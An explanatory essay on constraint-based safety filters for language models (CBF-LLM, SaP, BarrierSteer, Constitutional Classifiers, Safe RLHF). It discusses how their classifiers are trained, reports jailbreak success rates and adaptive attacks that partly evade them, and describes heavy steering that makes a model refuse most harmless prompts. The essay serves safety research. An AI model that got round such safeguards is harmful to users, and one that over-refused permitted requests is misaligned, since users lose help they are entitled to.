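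## Where does the classifier's idea of acceptable text come from?

Miyaoka and Inoue call CBF-LLM "learning-free" because adding the filter doesn't change the language model's weights, but the classifier inside the filter still has to be trained. For a filter against toxic language, they advise the developer to collect samples of toxic and non-toxic text and train a classification model on them. The developer therefore still needs a dataset, unless someone else has already trained a suitable classifier.

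### From labelled tweets to a safe set

The sentiment classifier in both CBF-LLM experiments comes from researchers at Cardiff University. They took the language model RoBERTa, trained it further on about 124 million tweets, and then fine-tuned it on about 45,000 tweets labelled negative, neutral or positive. The labels come from SemEval, a series of research competitions whose organisers paid crowdworkers to label the tweets.

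In CBF-LLM, a text is acceptable if the classifier rates it as similar to tweets that crowdworkers labelled positive. The workers judged how tweets sounded, not what a chatbot should say. For example, a gentle reply to a bereaved user may well sound sad, and the filter would then exclude it from the safe set.

The tweets may also explain why the strictest filter produced a string of hashtags. On Twitter, "#lovely" is an ordinary way to express pleasure, so a classifier trained on tweets is likely to score it highly. This is only a guess, as Miyaoka and Inoue didn't look into the cause.

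A developer who wants candid and kind feedback on business plans is unlikely to find a ready-made classifier for it. Miyaoka and Inoue compare designing the constraint function to building a good reward model, and say the key challenge is bringing human feedback and existing evaluation models into it. The developer still has to collect people's judgements, but uses them to train the classifier instead of the language model.

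### What the labels have to get right

A classifier normally needs examples of bad answers as well as good ones, whereas a set of demonstrations can consist entirely of good answers. Suppose the classifier gives each text a probability p of being acceptable, and training adds −ln p to the loss for every acceptable example and −ln(1 − p) for every unacceptable one. If the dataset contains only answers A (candid and kind) and B (curt), both labelled acceptable, a classifier that gives every text a p of 1 has a loss of zero, but it would also accept C (flattering) and D (insulting).

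In theory, a boundary around acceptable text can be drawn from safe examples alone. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) starts from earlier work that treats any mixture of known safe behaviours as safe and forbids everything else. This rule is cautious, because it may also forbid plenty of acceptable behaviour. It is also infeasible to compute for a language model with the usual algorithm. If each text is represented by 4,096 numbers, the computing time grows as the number of examples to the power of 2,048. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on both safe and unsafe examples.

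The labellers must also agree, at least roughly, on where the boundary lies, which raters who only compare answers don't have to do. Suppose 100 people label each of our four answers and the classifier learns the fraction p who accept it. If h is the score for "acceptable" minus the score for "unacceptable", then h = 2p − 1:

| Answer | Labellers who accept it | h |
|---|---|---|
| A, candid and kind | 98 | 0.96 |
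| B, candid and curt | 55 | 0.10 |
| C, flattering | 40 | −0.20 |
| D, insulting | 1 | −0.98 |

If the labellers were slightly more sensitive, 45 of them might accept B. Its h would then be −0.10, and the filter would block it. In RLHF, a similar shift in opinion would lower B's reward a little and make B somewhat less common.

An h built this way measures how many labellers object to a text, not how strongly they object. An answer that everyone finds slightly unhelpful gets −1, while one with a dangerous mistake gets 0.6 if only a fifth of the labellers know enough to notice it.

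Unfinished text is harder still, because the right label isn't obvious. Suppose A and C always begin with "Thanks for sharing this", while B and D never do. The words are harmless, but the user cares about what follows them. One solution is to score the opening by how often it leads to an acceptable answer. The base model writes A with probability 0.10 and C with probability 0.40, so only 20% of its answers that begin this way are acceptable, and h is −0.6. The filter would then block a polite opening because the base model usually follows it with flattery.

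A model fine-tuned on demonstrations of A would nearly always continue the same opening with A, so the opening would deserve a high score. The label for unfinished text therefore depends on which model will finish it. A developer who changes the language model may need to relabel the data, even if opinions about flattery have not changed.

Finally, the classifier must be accurate on the text that filtering produces, which may be quite unlike its training data. Developers usually measure its accuracy on ordinary text, but the filter searches for continuations that score well, and some score well only because the classifier is wrong about them. Reward models in RLHF have the same problem. Retraining them on the system's latest output helped, and the same approach would probably help here, but it requires collecting more labels.

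### Learning the set inside the model's hidden states

Two recent methods build the safe set from the language model's own hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token while predicting the next one. Both start from answers labelled safe or unsafe.

Chen and colleagues call their method SaP, short for Safety Polytope. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, like a room with many walls. They run the language model on the labelled answers, record its hidden states at the 20th layer, and convert each state into a list of 16,384 features, f. A state counts as safe if it is on the right side of every wall:

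φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every wall k,

where training sets the direction φₖ and position ξₖ of each wall. The main part of the loss is

safe examples: Σₖ max(0, κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ)

unsafe examples: max(0, κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z).

The loss is zero when each safe state is inside every boundary by at least κ and each unsafe state is at least κ beyond the boundary z that the algorithm assigns to it. Other terms keep the features sparse and the boundaries' weights small. While the model answers a user, SaP checks the state at each token. If the state is outside the safe region, the software takes 100 small steps to find a nearby state that is inside the region or close to it, and generation continues from there.

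BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues' method, replaces the flat walls with curved ones. Each wall is a small neural network b that should be zero or positive for safe states and at most −ε for unsafe ones. With a single wall, the loss is max(0, −b) for a safe example and λ × max(0, b + ε) for an unsafe one, where λ sets how much more the loss penalises missing an unsafe state than rejecting a safe one. BarrierSteer also calculates its correction with a formula instead of searching for it. On a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, this took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for SaP.

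In their main experiments, both methods give every token the label of the whole answer. If an answer is unsafe, so is the hidden state at its first word, even if that word is "Thanks". We can work out what BarrierSteer's loss does with such labels. Suppose a fraction p of the training examples at a particular state come from safe answers. The average loss is

p × max(0, −b) + λ(1 − p) × max(0, b + ε).

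Between −ε and 0, the slope of this expression is λ(1 − p) − p. The best b is therefore 0, which counts as safe, if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), and −ε if p is smaller. With λ = 1, a state is safe if most of the answers that passed through it were safe. With λ = 4, more than 80% must have been safe. "Thanks for sharing this", with a p of 0.2, would not count as safe at either value of λ.

So these classifiers learn from the labels to predict how an answer is likely to end, which could allow the system to step in before anything harmful appears. But the prediction holds only for the kinds of prompt and answer in the training data. The developer's choice of λ also moves the boundary, even when the labels stay the same.

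### How well the learned sets work

Chen and colleagues trained SaP on answers to adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of attempts to get harmful answers out of language models. They report that the share of harmful answers fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, hardly changed. Nearly all of Qwen's remaining 11.8% comes from the adaptive test, one of nine, where prompts succeeded every time with or without SaP. On the other eight tests, Qwen's average fell from 18.5% to 0.8%.

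The SaP paper reports that the method sometimes made Ministral's answers to adversarial prompts incoherent. An incoherent answer is unlikely to be harmful, so some of the improvement may come from answers that are useless rather than well behaved.

A classifier's test accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it works as a constraint. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network of the same size on the same task and used it for steering in place of SaP. For Ministral, the network classified 92.9% of the test examples correctly, compared with 90.8% for SaP. But harmful answers averaged about 41% across the nine tests when the network was used for steering, and about 3% with SaP. Steering pushes hidden states into regions where the training data had few examples, and the network's accuracy evidently didn't hold there.

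Another test used SaP's classifier to refuse instead of steer, replacing the next token with "Sorry" whenever a state fell outside the classifier's boundaries. Ministral's MMLU score dropped from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the classifier must have rejected many harmless exam questions. It made the same errors when SaP steered, but the corrections were apparently too small to change the model's answers.

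Tran and colleagues tested both methods on HarmBench and measured school mathematics with a benchmark called GSM8K:

| Model | Harmful answers, no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Mathematics, no defence | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 64.2% | 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
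| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 24.9% | 13.0% |

BarrierSteer did much better than SaP on every model. The table leaves out prompts adapted to the defended model, against which BarrierSteer's results were more mixed. These prompts' success rate fell from 72% to 1.6% for Llama2 but only from 70% to 53% for Gemma, where repeated runs also varied widely.

Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer preserves the models' usefulness. That is fair for three of the four models, but Qwen lost about half its mathematics score. The loss was almost the same with steering ten times weaker, and SaP caused a similar loss, so the cause may be something in the steering set-up that both methods share rather than the classifier.

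SaP's results for Llama2 differ between the two papers. On the eight tests that exclude adapted prompts, Chen and colleagues' figures show harmful answers falling from 7.0% to 0.05%. Tran and colleagues found no improvement. One possible reason is that they divided the data differently. Chen and colleagues held back a fifth of the prompts from training, so the same harmful request could appear, in different words, in both the training and held-out prompts. Tran and colleagues kept all prompts for 80 kinds of harmful behaviour out of training. If that is why the results differ, SaP learned to recognise particular requests more than harm in general.

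The two papers also disagree about what shape the safe set should have. Chen and colleagues credit SaP's success to flat boundaries, while Tran and colleagues credit BarrierSteer's to curved ones. In a test that changed only the shape of BarrierSteer's boundaries, 2.9% of answers were harmful with flat boundaries and 0.9% with curved ones, compared with 22.8% without steering. The shape seems to matter less than either paper's main comparison suggests.

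That test combined 14 classifiers, each trained on one category of harm. On average, a single classifier cut harmful answers across all 14 categories from 22.8% to 4.7%. This helps safety, but it also suggests that a classifier trained on one category learns something much broader than that category. For example, it may detect when the model complies with any kind of dubious request.

The classifier's mistakes did more harm when the steering was stronger. When Tran and colleagues raised the steering strength for Qwen to 100 times its usual value, the model refused 77% of the harmless prompts in a test of over-caution, up from 29%, and its MMLU score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

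Tran and colleagues say that the labels can come from human annotators or automated safety classifiers. The automated classifier they cite is HarmBench's, which they also used to score their results. Where it supplied the training labels, BarrierSteer learned to imitate the same classifier that later scored its results, and that classifier had itself been trained on its own dataset.

### Why the guarantee doesn't vouch for the classifier

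Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are "conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property". The mathematics can't establish that this condition holds, because it takes the constraint function as given.

Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025) make this especially clear in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, although that isn't their aim. They prove that in their simplified model, where the filter adjusts only the first token, any function that meets some mild assumptions is a control barrier function. In their version of this design, Singh and colleagues assume that the classifier's score is smooth and isn't flat where the filter operates, and that changing the first token can move the last one in any direction.

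These conditions don't depend on what the score measures. If a toxicity score is smooth and never flat, so is its negative. The negative would also be a control barrier function, and the filter would keep the text toxic with the same guarantee. The theorem is useful to developers because it implies that almost any classifier can be enforced in this model, but this also means that meeting the conditions is no evidence that a classifier is good.

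### A margin against small errors

Singh and colleagues' filter, from October 2026, enforces its safety margin, ε, with a barrier Lyapunov function. This acts as a penalty that grows without limit as h approaches ε:

V(h) = ln( h / (h − ε) ).

The developer also chooses a target, h_c, above the margin. The filter requires the penalty to shrink towards its value at the target:

dV/dt ≤ −β (V(h) − V(h_c)),

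where β sets how quickly. In their simulation ε is 0.1, h_c is 0.3 and β is 2, which gives the following requirements:

| h | What h must do |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | fall no faster than 0.28 per unit of time |
| 0.30 | not fall |
| 0.20 | rise at 0.12 or faster |
| 0.11 | rise at 0.04 or faster |

An ordinary control barrier function would let h fall in all four cases, as long as it slowed down on the way to zero. With the new filter, h never drops below the target, or below its starting value if that was lower. The proof assumes that h starts above the margin and isn't already falling too fast, and that the filter can make corrections continuously and as large as necessary.

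The test was tiny, with a transformer that had only two tokens, each represented by a point on a circle. The classifier measured the angle between the second token and a "safe direction" the researchers had picked. A token was safe within 60 degrees of this direction and satisfied the margin within about 53 degrees. In 150 trials, the median closest approach to the edge of the safe set was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with Silvestre and colleagues' filter. But the new filter intervened about 56 times as forcefully, by the researchers' measure of effort.

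The text never left the safe set, but in two trials (1.3%) it broke the margin that the theorem guarantees. Singh and colleagues suggest, but haven't confirmed, that this happened because the simulation made corrections in separate steps instead of continuously. When they added adversarial disturbances, the text left the safe set in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the older one. With disturbances twice as large, the figures were 65% and 78%.

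This is reasonable evidence that a margin gives some protection against small disturbances. We can learn little from it about errors in a real classifier, because the simulation had no labelled data or human opinion for the classifier to get wrong.

### Classifiers trained on examples of written rules

A developer can write down what is acceptable instead of collecting labelled texts. Anthropic did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a system for stopping its models from helping with especially dangerous requests, such as those about chemical weapons. Its "constitution" is a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Anthropic gives the example of permitting recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

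A language model then uses the rules to generate prompts and answers of both kinds, and other steps vary their wording, style and language. Anthropic trained two classifiers on these synthetic examples, one to check what users write and one to check what the model writes. The second estimates at every token whether the finished answer will be harmful, so it has the same difficulty with unfinished text as SaP and BarrierSteer.

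Chen and colleagues call the results of this approach highly promising. Anthropic reported that the version it considered fit for use raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

The classifier is still trained on a dataset, but the rules determine what goes into it. Bad examples become easy to produce, and a developer who changes a rule can generate a new dataset without hiring labellers.

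But the generating model has to interpret the rules, just as the AI grader does in Constitutional AI. If a rule forbids undeserved praise and the model thinks every new business deserves encouragement, some of its acceptable examples will be flattery, and the classifier will learn to accept them. People have to read a sample of the examples to check for such mistakes. They also have to write the rules, decide how many harmless requests they are willing to refuse, and judge whether the answers that get past the classifier are really harmful. Anthropic relied on thousands of hours of work by outside testers for that last judgement.

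Anthropic's 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. It also uses simple classifiers on the language model's hidden states, much as SaP does. These take little compute and run on all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. Anthropic reports that the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. The extra context helps the classifier apply the rules, but people still have to decide what the rules are and how suspicious an exchange must look before the larger classifier examines it.

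### Classifiers that read the rules at run time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, takes a content policy from the developer along with the text to be classified, and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy before giving its verdict. The developer can change the policy between requests without training anything. Of these systems, it is the closest to a specification with no dataset, at least from the developer's point of view.

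OpenAI still had to train the model to read policies, and that training affects how it interprets every new one. The company also says that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so the examples evidently contain information that a written policy lacks. Perhaps they cover borderline cases that the policy's writer never considered.

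gpt-oss-safeguard would also be awkward to use as the constraint function in CBF-LLM. The one-token filter scores at least 30 candidates for each output token, so a 100-token answer would require at least 3,000 rounds of reading the policy and reasoning about it. The version that checks blocks of three tokens, with two candidates per block, would require at least 68 rounds.

A verdict of "allowed" or "forbidden" also isn't a graded score. If h can only be 1 or −1, and the text is acceptable so far, the rule h(x ⊕ t) ≥ γh(x) permits the same tokens for every γ from 0 to 1, so the filter becomes a plain blocklist. The developer could get a graded score by asking the model for a number between 0 and 100, or by using its probability of answering "allowed". But they would have to compare the scores with human-labelled texts to find out whether 60 means anything different from 80.

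## What can a constraint specify that examples and rewards cannot, and what does it leave open?

Suppose the classifier is perfect, so that the safe set S contains exactly the answers the developer finds acceptable. A filter built on it can block every other answer, but the base model still determines which acceptable answers are written and how often, because S specifies neither.

### A constraint and the model beneath it

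Write P(S) for the total probability that the base model gives to acceptable answers. Of all the distributions that never leave S, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model is

Q*(a) = P(a) / P(S) for every answer a in S, and 0 for every other answer.

In statistical terms, this conditions the base model on S. The proof for the filter's choice of a single token also works with whole answers in place of tokens. The size of the change is −ln P(S).

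As with single tokens, this is the limiting case of the RLHF optimum in which the reward is 0 inside S and minus infinity outside. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a dialogue system that must never swear but is otherwise free to behave normally. The paper's formula mistakenly gives swearing a weight of 1 and everything else 0, but the next sentence makes the intention clear. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the general proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

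A finite penalty can make an answer rare but can't rule it out completely. If C (flattering) and D (insulting) each had a reward of −5 and the other two answers had a reward of 0, the model would still write C or D about 1% of the time at β = 1.

The swearing rule is hard to express with demonstrations or comparisons. To convey it with demonstrations, a developer would have to show everything the system may still do, and training on them would also teach the style of whoever wrote them. Comparisons can show that clean answers are better than obscene ones, but the rewards fitted to them have no zero point to separate allowed answers from forbidden ones, and the gap between any two answers is finite unless the raters are unanimous. A constraint can express both parts of the rule, that the system must never swear and that it should otherwise behave as before.

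A constraint leaves the choice among acceptable texts to the base model. Korbak and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text. With a constraint alone, every acceptable text scores the same, so a model that answered every question with "Have a nice day!" would satisfy a positivity rule. Staying close to the base model keeps the answers varied and relevant.

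### The same request under all four methods

For the business plan, if S contains only A (candid and kind) and B (candid and curt), conditioning gives A 0.25 and B 0.75, as the filter did. If the classifier detects only insults, S also includes C, and the result is A 0.125, B 0.375 and C 0.5. The table compares these with the earlier results:

| Method | Specification | A | B | C | D | KL from base model |
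|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| SFT | Eight demonstrations of A, two of B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| In-context demonstrations | Three curt answers on other subjects | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | Comparisons that put A first and tie B with C | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| RLHF, β = 0.5 | The same comparisons | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
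| Constraint | A and B are acceptable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Constraint | Only D is unacceptable | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |

The rows show which features of the behaviour each specification can change, but not which method is best, because they use different data. The base model writes A and B in a ratio of 1 to 3. SFT changes the ratio to 4 to 1, and prompting and RLHF also shift it towards A. Both constraints leave it at exactly 1 to 3.

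A million more labelled texts would not change this, because A and B would still have the same label. The developer could redraw the boundary so that only A is acceptable, but then the model would write A every time, with a KL divergence of 2.30. A user who prefers curt feedback could never get it. So a constraint can express a preference for A over B only by forbidding B.

In the last row, flattery rises from 0.40 to 0.50 as a side effect. Conditioning raises the probability of every permitted answer by the same factor, so a filter against one fault makes every fault it doesn't screen for more common.

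### Conditioning by trial and error

Korbak and colleagues treat choosing a target distribution and sampling from it as separate problems. A developer can choose the wrong target or approximate the right one badly.

The simplest way to sample from a conditioned model is rejection sampling. The software generates a whole answer, discards it if it is unacceptable and tries again. The accepted answers follow the conditioned model's distribution exactly. On average, this takes 2.5 attempts for S = {A, B}, but a thousand if only one answer in a thousand is acceptable, and the user sees nothing until an answer passes.

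A developer can also train the model to meet the constraint. Korbak and colleagues describe 2021 work by Khalifa and colleagues that fine-tunes a model towards a target of this kind, with results comparable to RLHF's training stage. Training puts the constraint into the weights, so it no longer slows generation, but the model matches the target only approximately and the developer can't simply switch the constraint off.

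### Why filtering each token gives a different answer

Filters such as CBF-LLM avoid the wasted attempts by rejecting tokens during generation. Each rejection makes the smallest possible change at that token, but the combined change to the whole answer is not the smallest possible.

A base model might assign equal probability to two openings, with 10% of continuations acceptable after the first and 90% after the second. Conditioning on the whole answer being acceptable keeps 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of the probability from the first opening and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 from the second, so their shares become 0.1 and 0.9. A token filter accepts both openings, leaving each at 0.5, and rejects only later tokens. Half the final answers then start with the first opening, five times its share under conditioning. The KL divergence from the base model over whole answers is 1.20 nats with the filter, compared with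 0.69 under conditioning.

The same thing happens with the polite opening "Thanks for sharing this", which only A and C use. The base model begins this way half the time, and goes on to an acceptable answer in 20% of those cases and in 60% of the others. With the same safe set {A, B}, the result depends on how the system treats the polite opening:

| Treatment of each opening | A | B | KL from base model |
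|---|---|---|---|
| Weight it by its chance of ending acceptably | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Permit it, and reject only later tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| Block it if that chance is below half | 0 | 1 | 1.20 |

The second row would suit this developer best, but only by luck. Permitting both openings would also give A half the probability if the base model followed the polite opening with flattery 99% of the time.

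*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule. At each step, the filter divides the permitted tokens' probabilities by their total, so an answer's final probability is its original probability divided by the product of those totals. In the case of A and B, the filter permits every token at the first step. At the second, the permitted tokens hold 20% of the probability on the way to A and 60% on the way to B, so the filter multiplies A's probability by 5 and B's by only 1.67. The more probability the filter removes on the way to an answer, the more it favours that answer.

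### Evidence from grammars

Researchers have studied this distortion mainly in software that makes a model's output follow a formal grammar, such as the rules of a programming language. The software masks any token that could not lead to a valid output. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that permits only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only 00000, which the model would almost never have written without the grammar.

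*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out a version in which the model picks each digit by a fair coin flip. The grammar permits 17 strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

The exact correction is to multiply each candidate token's probability by the chance that the model, left to itself, would go on to finish with a valid text:

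Q(t | x) ∝ P(t | x) × c(x ⊕ t).

Park and colleagues call c the expected future grammaticality. For the business plan, the polite opening gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the other gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which rescale to the correct 0.25 and 0.75. Ordinary masking in effect sets c to 1 whenever a valid ending is possible, however unlikely. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a class of faster grammar-constrained generators has the same bias.

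Calculating c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, which is feasible only for simple grammars. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability it masked after each opening. Once it has sampled 00000, the record shows that hardly any valid probability lies behind an initial 0, so it starts with 0 less often afterwards. Park and colleagues prove that ASAp converges to the correct distribution, but this can take many samples for each prompt.

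Özgü and colleagues' alternative, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. They generate 1,000 unfiltered outputs per grammar, check which are valid, and train a small model to predict validity from the state of the grammar-checking software and the next token. Averaged over their grammars, the fuller versions of SHIM had a KL divergence from the correct distribution that was a quarter to a fifth of masking's and about a tenth of ASAp's. Generation with SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. So ASAp was less accurate than masking, which it was meant to improve on, at least with the number of samples it had. In *AdapTrack* (2025), ASAp did much better than masking on a binary-string task like the one above, and about as well as masking on two other datasets.

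SHIM labels every token of an output according to whether the finished output was valid. SaP and BarrierSteer, the two methods that steer a model's hidden states, label their training data in much the same way but use the prediction as a boundary. The calculation above suggests that they should use it as a weight. If an opening has a 20% chance of ending well, the model should choose it less often, but a boundary at 50% rules it out.

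A developer could probably train a SHIM-like correction for a tone classifier by generating answers from the base model and scoring the finished texts. This would be harder than training one for a grammar, because a parser tracks exactly which endings remain possible and tone has no equivalent. The correction would also depend on the prompt, since a polite opening is much more likely to lead to flattery when the prompt presents a bad plan than when it presents a good one.

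The distortion shows that the filter doesn't interfere as little as possible, but it isn't a reason to do without one. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that if the model's reasoning is held fixed, masking generally improves the final answer, because it removes only invalid outputs and moves their probability to valid ones. In the business plan example, the share of acceptable answers rises from 40% to 100% in all three rows.

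A developer can also train the model to work well under the mask. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and reports an average gain of 9.8 points on three structured-output tasks, with no extra overhead during generation. But the model is then trained for a particular mask, so a new grammar may require new training.

### Adding, removing and combining rules

Miyaoka and Inoue's main argument for filters is that a developer can revise them without retraining the model, and conditioning supports this. Conditioning on two safe sets in turn, in either order, gives the same result as conditioning on their intersection. Filtering out insults and then flattery gives A a probability of 0.25 and B 0.75, as does filtering in the reverse order. If the developer later drops the insult filter, the model behaves exactly as if that filter had never been applied. Fine-tuning doesn't have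 this property, because training on a second dataset can undo some of what the model learned from the first.

Tran and colleagues merge several learned constraints into one, so that their steering formula can handle them together. For constraints b₁ to b_K, each zero or positive when satisfied, they use

B = −(1/κ) ln( exp(−κb₁) + … + exp(−κb_K) ),

which is a smooth function slightly below the smallest of them. With κ = 10, constraints at 0.3 and 0.5 merge into 0.287. If B is zero or positive, then so is every separate constraint. The reverse isn't true. Two constraints that are both satisfied at 0.05 merge into −0.02, so the system would correct a state that breaks neither rule. The gap can be as large as ln(K)/κ, which for 14 constraints and κ = 10 is 0.26. A larger κ narrows it but makes the merged boundary change direction more sharply.

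Rules that are reasonable separately may allow very few answers when combined. If one rule requires the feedback to mention the plan's problems, A and B pass. If another requires a positive tone, A and C pass, so only A satisfies both. A third rule that answers must be shorter than twenty words would exclude A too if only the curt answer and the insult are that short. No answer would then satisfy all three rules, so P(S) would be zero and the conditioned distribution wouldn't exist.

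RLHF doesn't have this problem. With one reward for each rule, the model would learn to give whichever answer scored best overall, perhaps a kind answer of thirty words. A developer who treats every rule as absolute loses that flexibility, so it makes sense to keep constraints for the few rules that have no exceptions.

### Is there really no trade-off with helpfulness?

When a single reward covers both helpfulness and harm, an answer's helpfulness can outweigh its harm. This happened on a quarter of the jailbreaks in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment. With a constraint, no amount of helpfulness can get an answer into S.

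The developer still has to make the trade-off, but does so when drawing the boundary. A strict boundary excludes some useful answers, and a loose one admits some harmful ones. In the business plan example, the average reward from the raters is 1.25 under both the constraint {A, B} and RLHF at β = 1. Reaching that average takes a KL divergence of 0.92 under the constraint but only 0.26 under RLHF, because the constraint removes flattery, which these raters like as much as curt candour. The extra divergence is worthwhile if the raters overvalue flattery and wasted if they don't.

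### When few of the model's answers are acceptable

A constrained model can only produce answers that the base model already produces. If the base model gives candid and kind feedback once in a thousand attempts and curt feedback 30% of the time, conditioning on the answer being one of these two kinds makes only about 0.3% of answers candid and kind.

A poor base model also makes the classifier's errors more serious. Suppose a classifier accepts every good answer and 1% of bad ones. If 40% of the base model's answers are good, about 1.5% of the accepted answers are bad. If only 1% are good, about half of the accepted answers are bad, because the base model produces 99 bad answers for each good one and the classifier accepts about one of those 99.

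Rejection sampling also takes more attempts in this situation, since it needs 1/P(S) of them on average. Filtering works best as a light correction to a model that already behaves mostly well, which in practice means one whose developer has used demonstrations, comparisons or both. If we first apply RLHF at β = 1 and then condition on {A, B}, the probabilities are 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B. The comparisons add the preference for A, which the constraint couldn't express, and the constraint removes the flattery that the comparisons rewarded.

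### A reward with a limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) builds this combination into training. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Then they ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for each quality.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Rankings alone can't give these scores a meaningful zero point, so the labels are used to set one. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. They treat each "unsafe" label as a comparison in which the labelled answer was more harmful than this imaginary one, and each "safe" label as the opposite.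 A positive cost then means an answer is unsafe, and a negative cost means it is safe.

Dai and colleagues would ideally maximise the reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero, which is a safe set in all but name. They say that reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they limit the average instead:

average cost + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. An average is a much weaker requirement. If 80% of answers have a cost of −2 and 20% have a cost of +3, the average is −1, and the model passes with d = 0 although a fifth of its answers are unsafe.

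Training enforces the limit by maximising reward − λ × cost and adjusting λ, a Lagrange multiplier, along the way. The multiplier rises when the average cost is over the limit, which gives harm more weight relative to helpfulness, and falls when the average cost is under it.

In the business plan example, suppose A and B have a cost of −1, C and D have a cost of +1, and d is 0.8. The constraint then permits C or D in at most 10% of answers. Starting from the base model, with the raters' rewards and β = 1, λ settles at 0.93, and the model's probabilities are 0.43 for A, 0.47 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.00 for D. Almost all of the permitted 10% goes to C, the flattering answer, because the raters like flattery. As λ increases towards infinity, the probabilities approach 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B, the same as filtering after RLHF.

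Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and ran three rounds of training. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model to find new training prompts. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In human ratings, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent on the usual Elo scale to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with Alpaca. The evaluation prompts included a tenth of those found in the attacks, so the test had some hard cases, but Alpaca was a weak starting point with little or no safety training.

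Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the judgements more consistent. Workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, but only 61.7% when asked for a single overall preference. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the overall preferences, helpfulness improved a lot, but harmlessness improved much less than it did with Safe RLHF.

The Safe RLHF paper also tested subtracting the cost with a fixed weight, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. As judged by GPT-4, high and low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the middle weights improved both but by less than Safe RLHF did. This is slightly puzzling, because in the idealised calculation a fixed weight of 0.93 gives the same model as the moving multiplier λ. The benefit may come from how λ adapts during training, or the seven weights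 may have missed the best value. Either way, a developer can choose a limit on harm more easily than guess the weight that produces it.

When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's raw scores as the cost, instead of a cost model trained on both labels and rankings, harmlessness improved much less. Unlike labels, rankings show which of two unsafe answers is closer to safe, so training can move the model toward safer answers even when both are unsafe.

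Later methods change how strict the limit is or where it applies. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one successor, HC-RLHF, replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. The paper's own method trades reward against cost during generation, without changing the model's weights. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks on the model's inputs and outputs, which is sensible because an average limit can't rule out any particular answer.

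### Something to do instead of refusing

The constraint also doesn't determine what a filter should do when it rejects an answer. In the business plan example, the base model writes C or D 60% of the time. Replacing each of these with a refusal leaves A at 0.10 and B at 0.30, and 60% of users get no feedback. Replacing each with a prepared answer like A raises A to 0.70 and leaves B at 0.30, at a KL divergence of 1.36. That is far more A than conditioning produces, because the prepared answer is in effect a demonstration, which adds information about what the developer wants.

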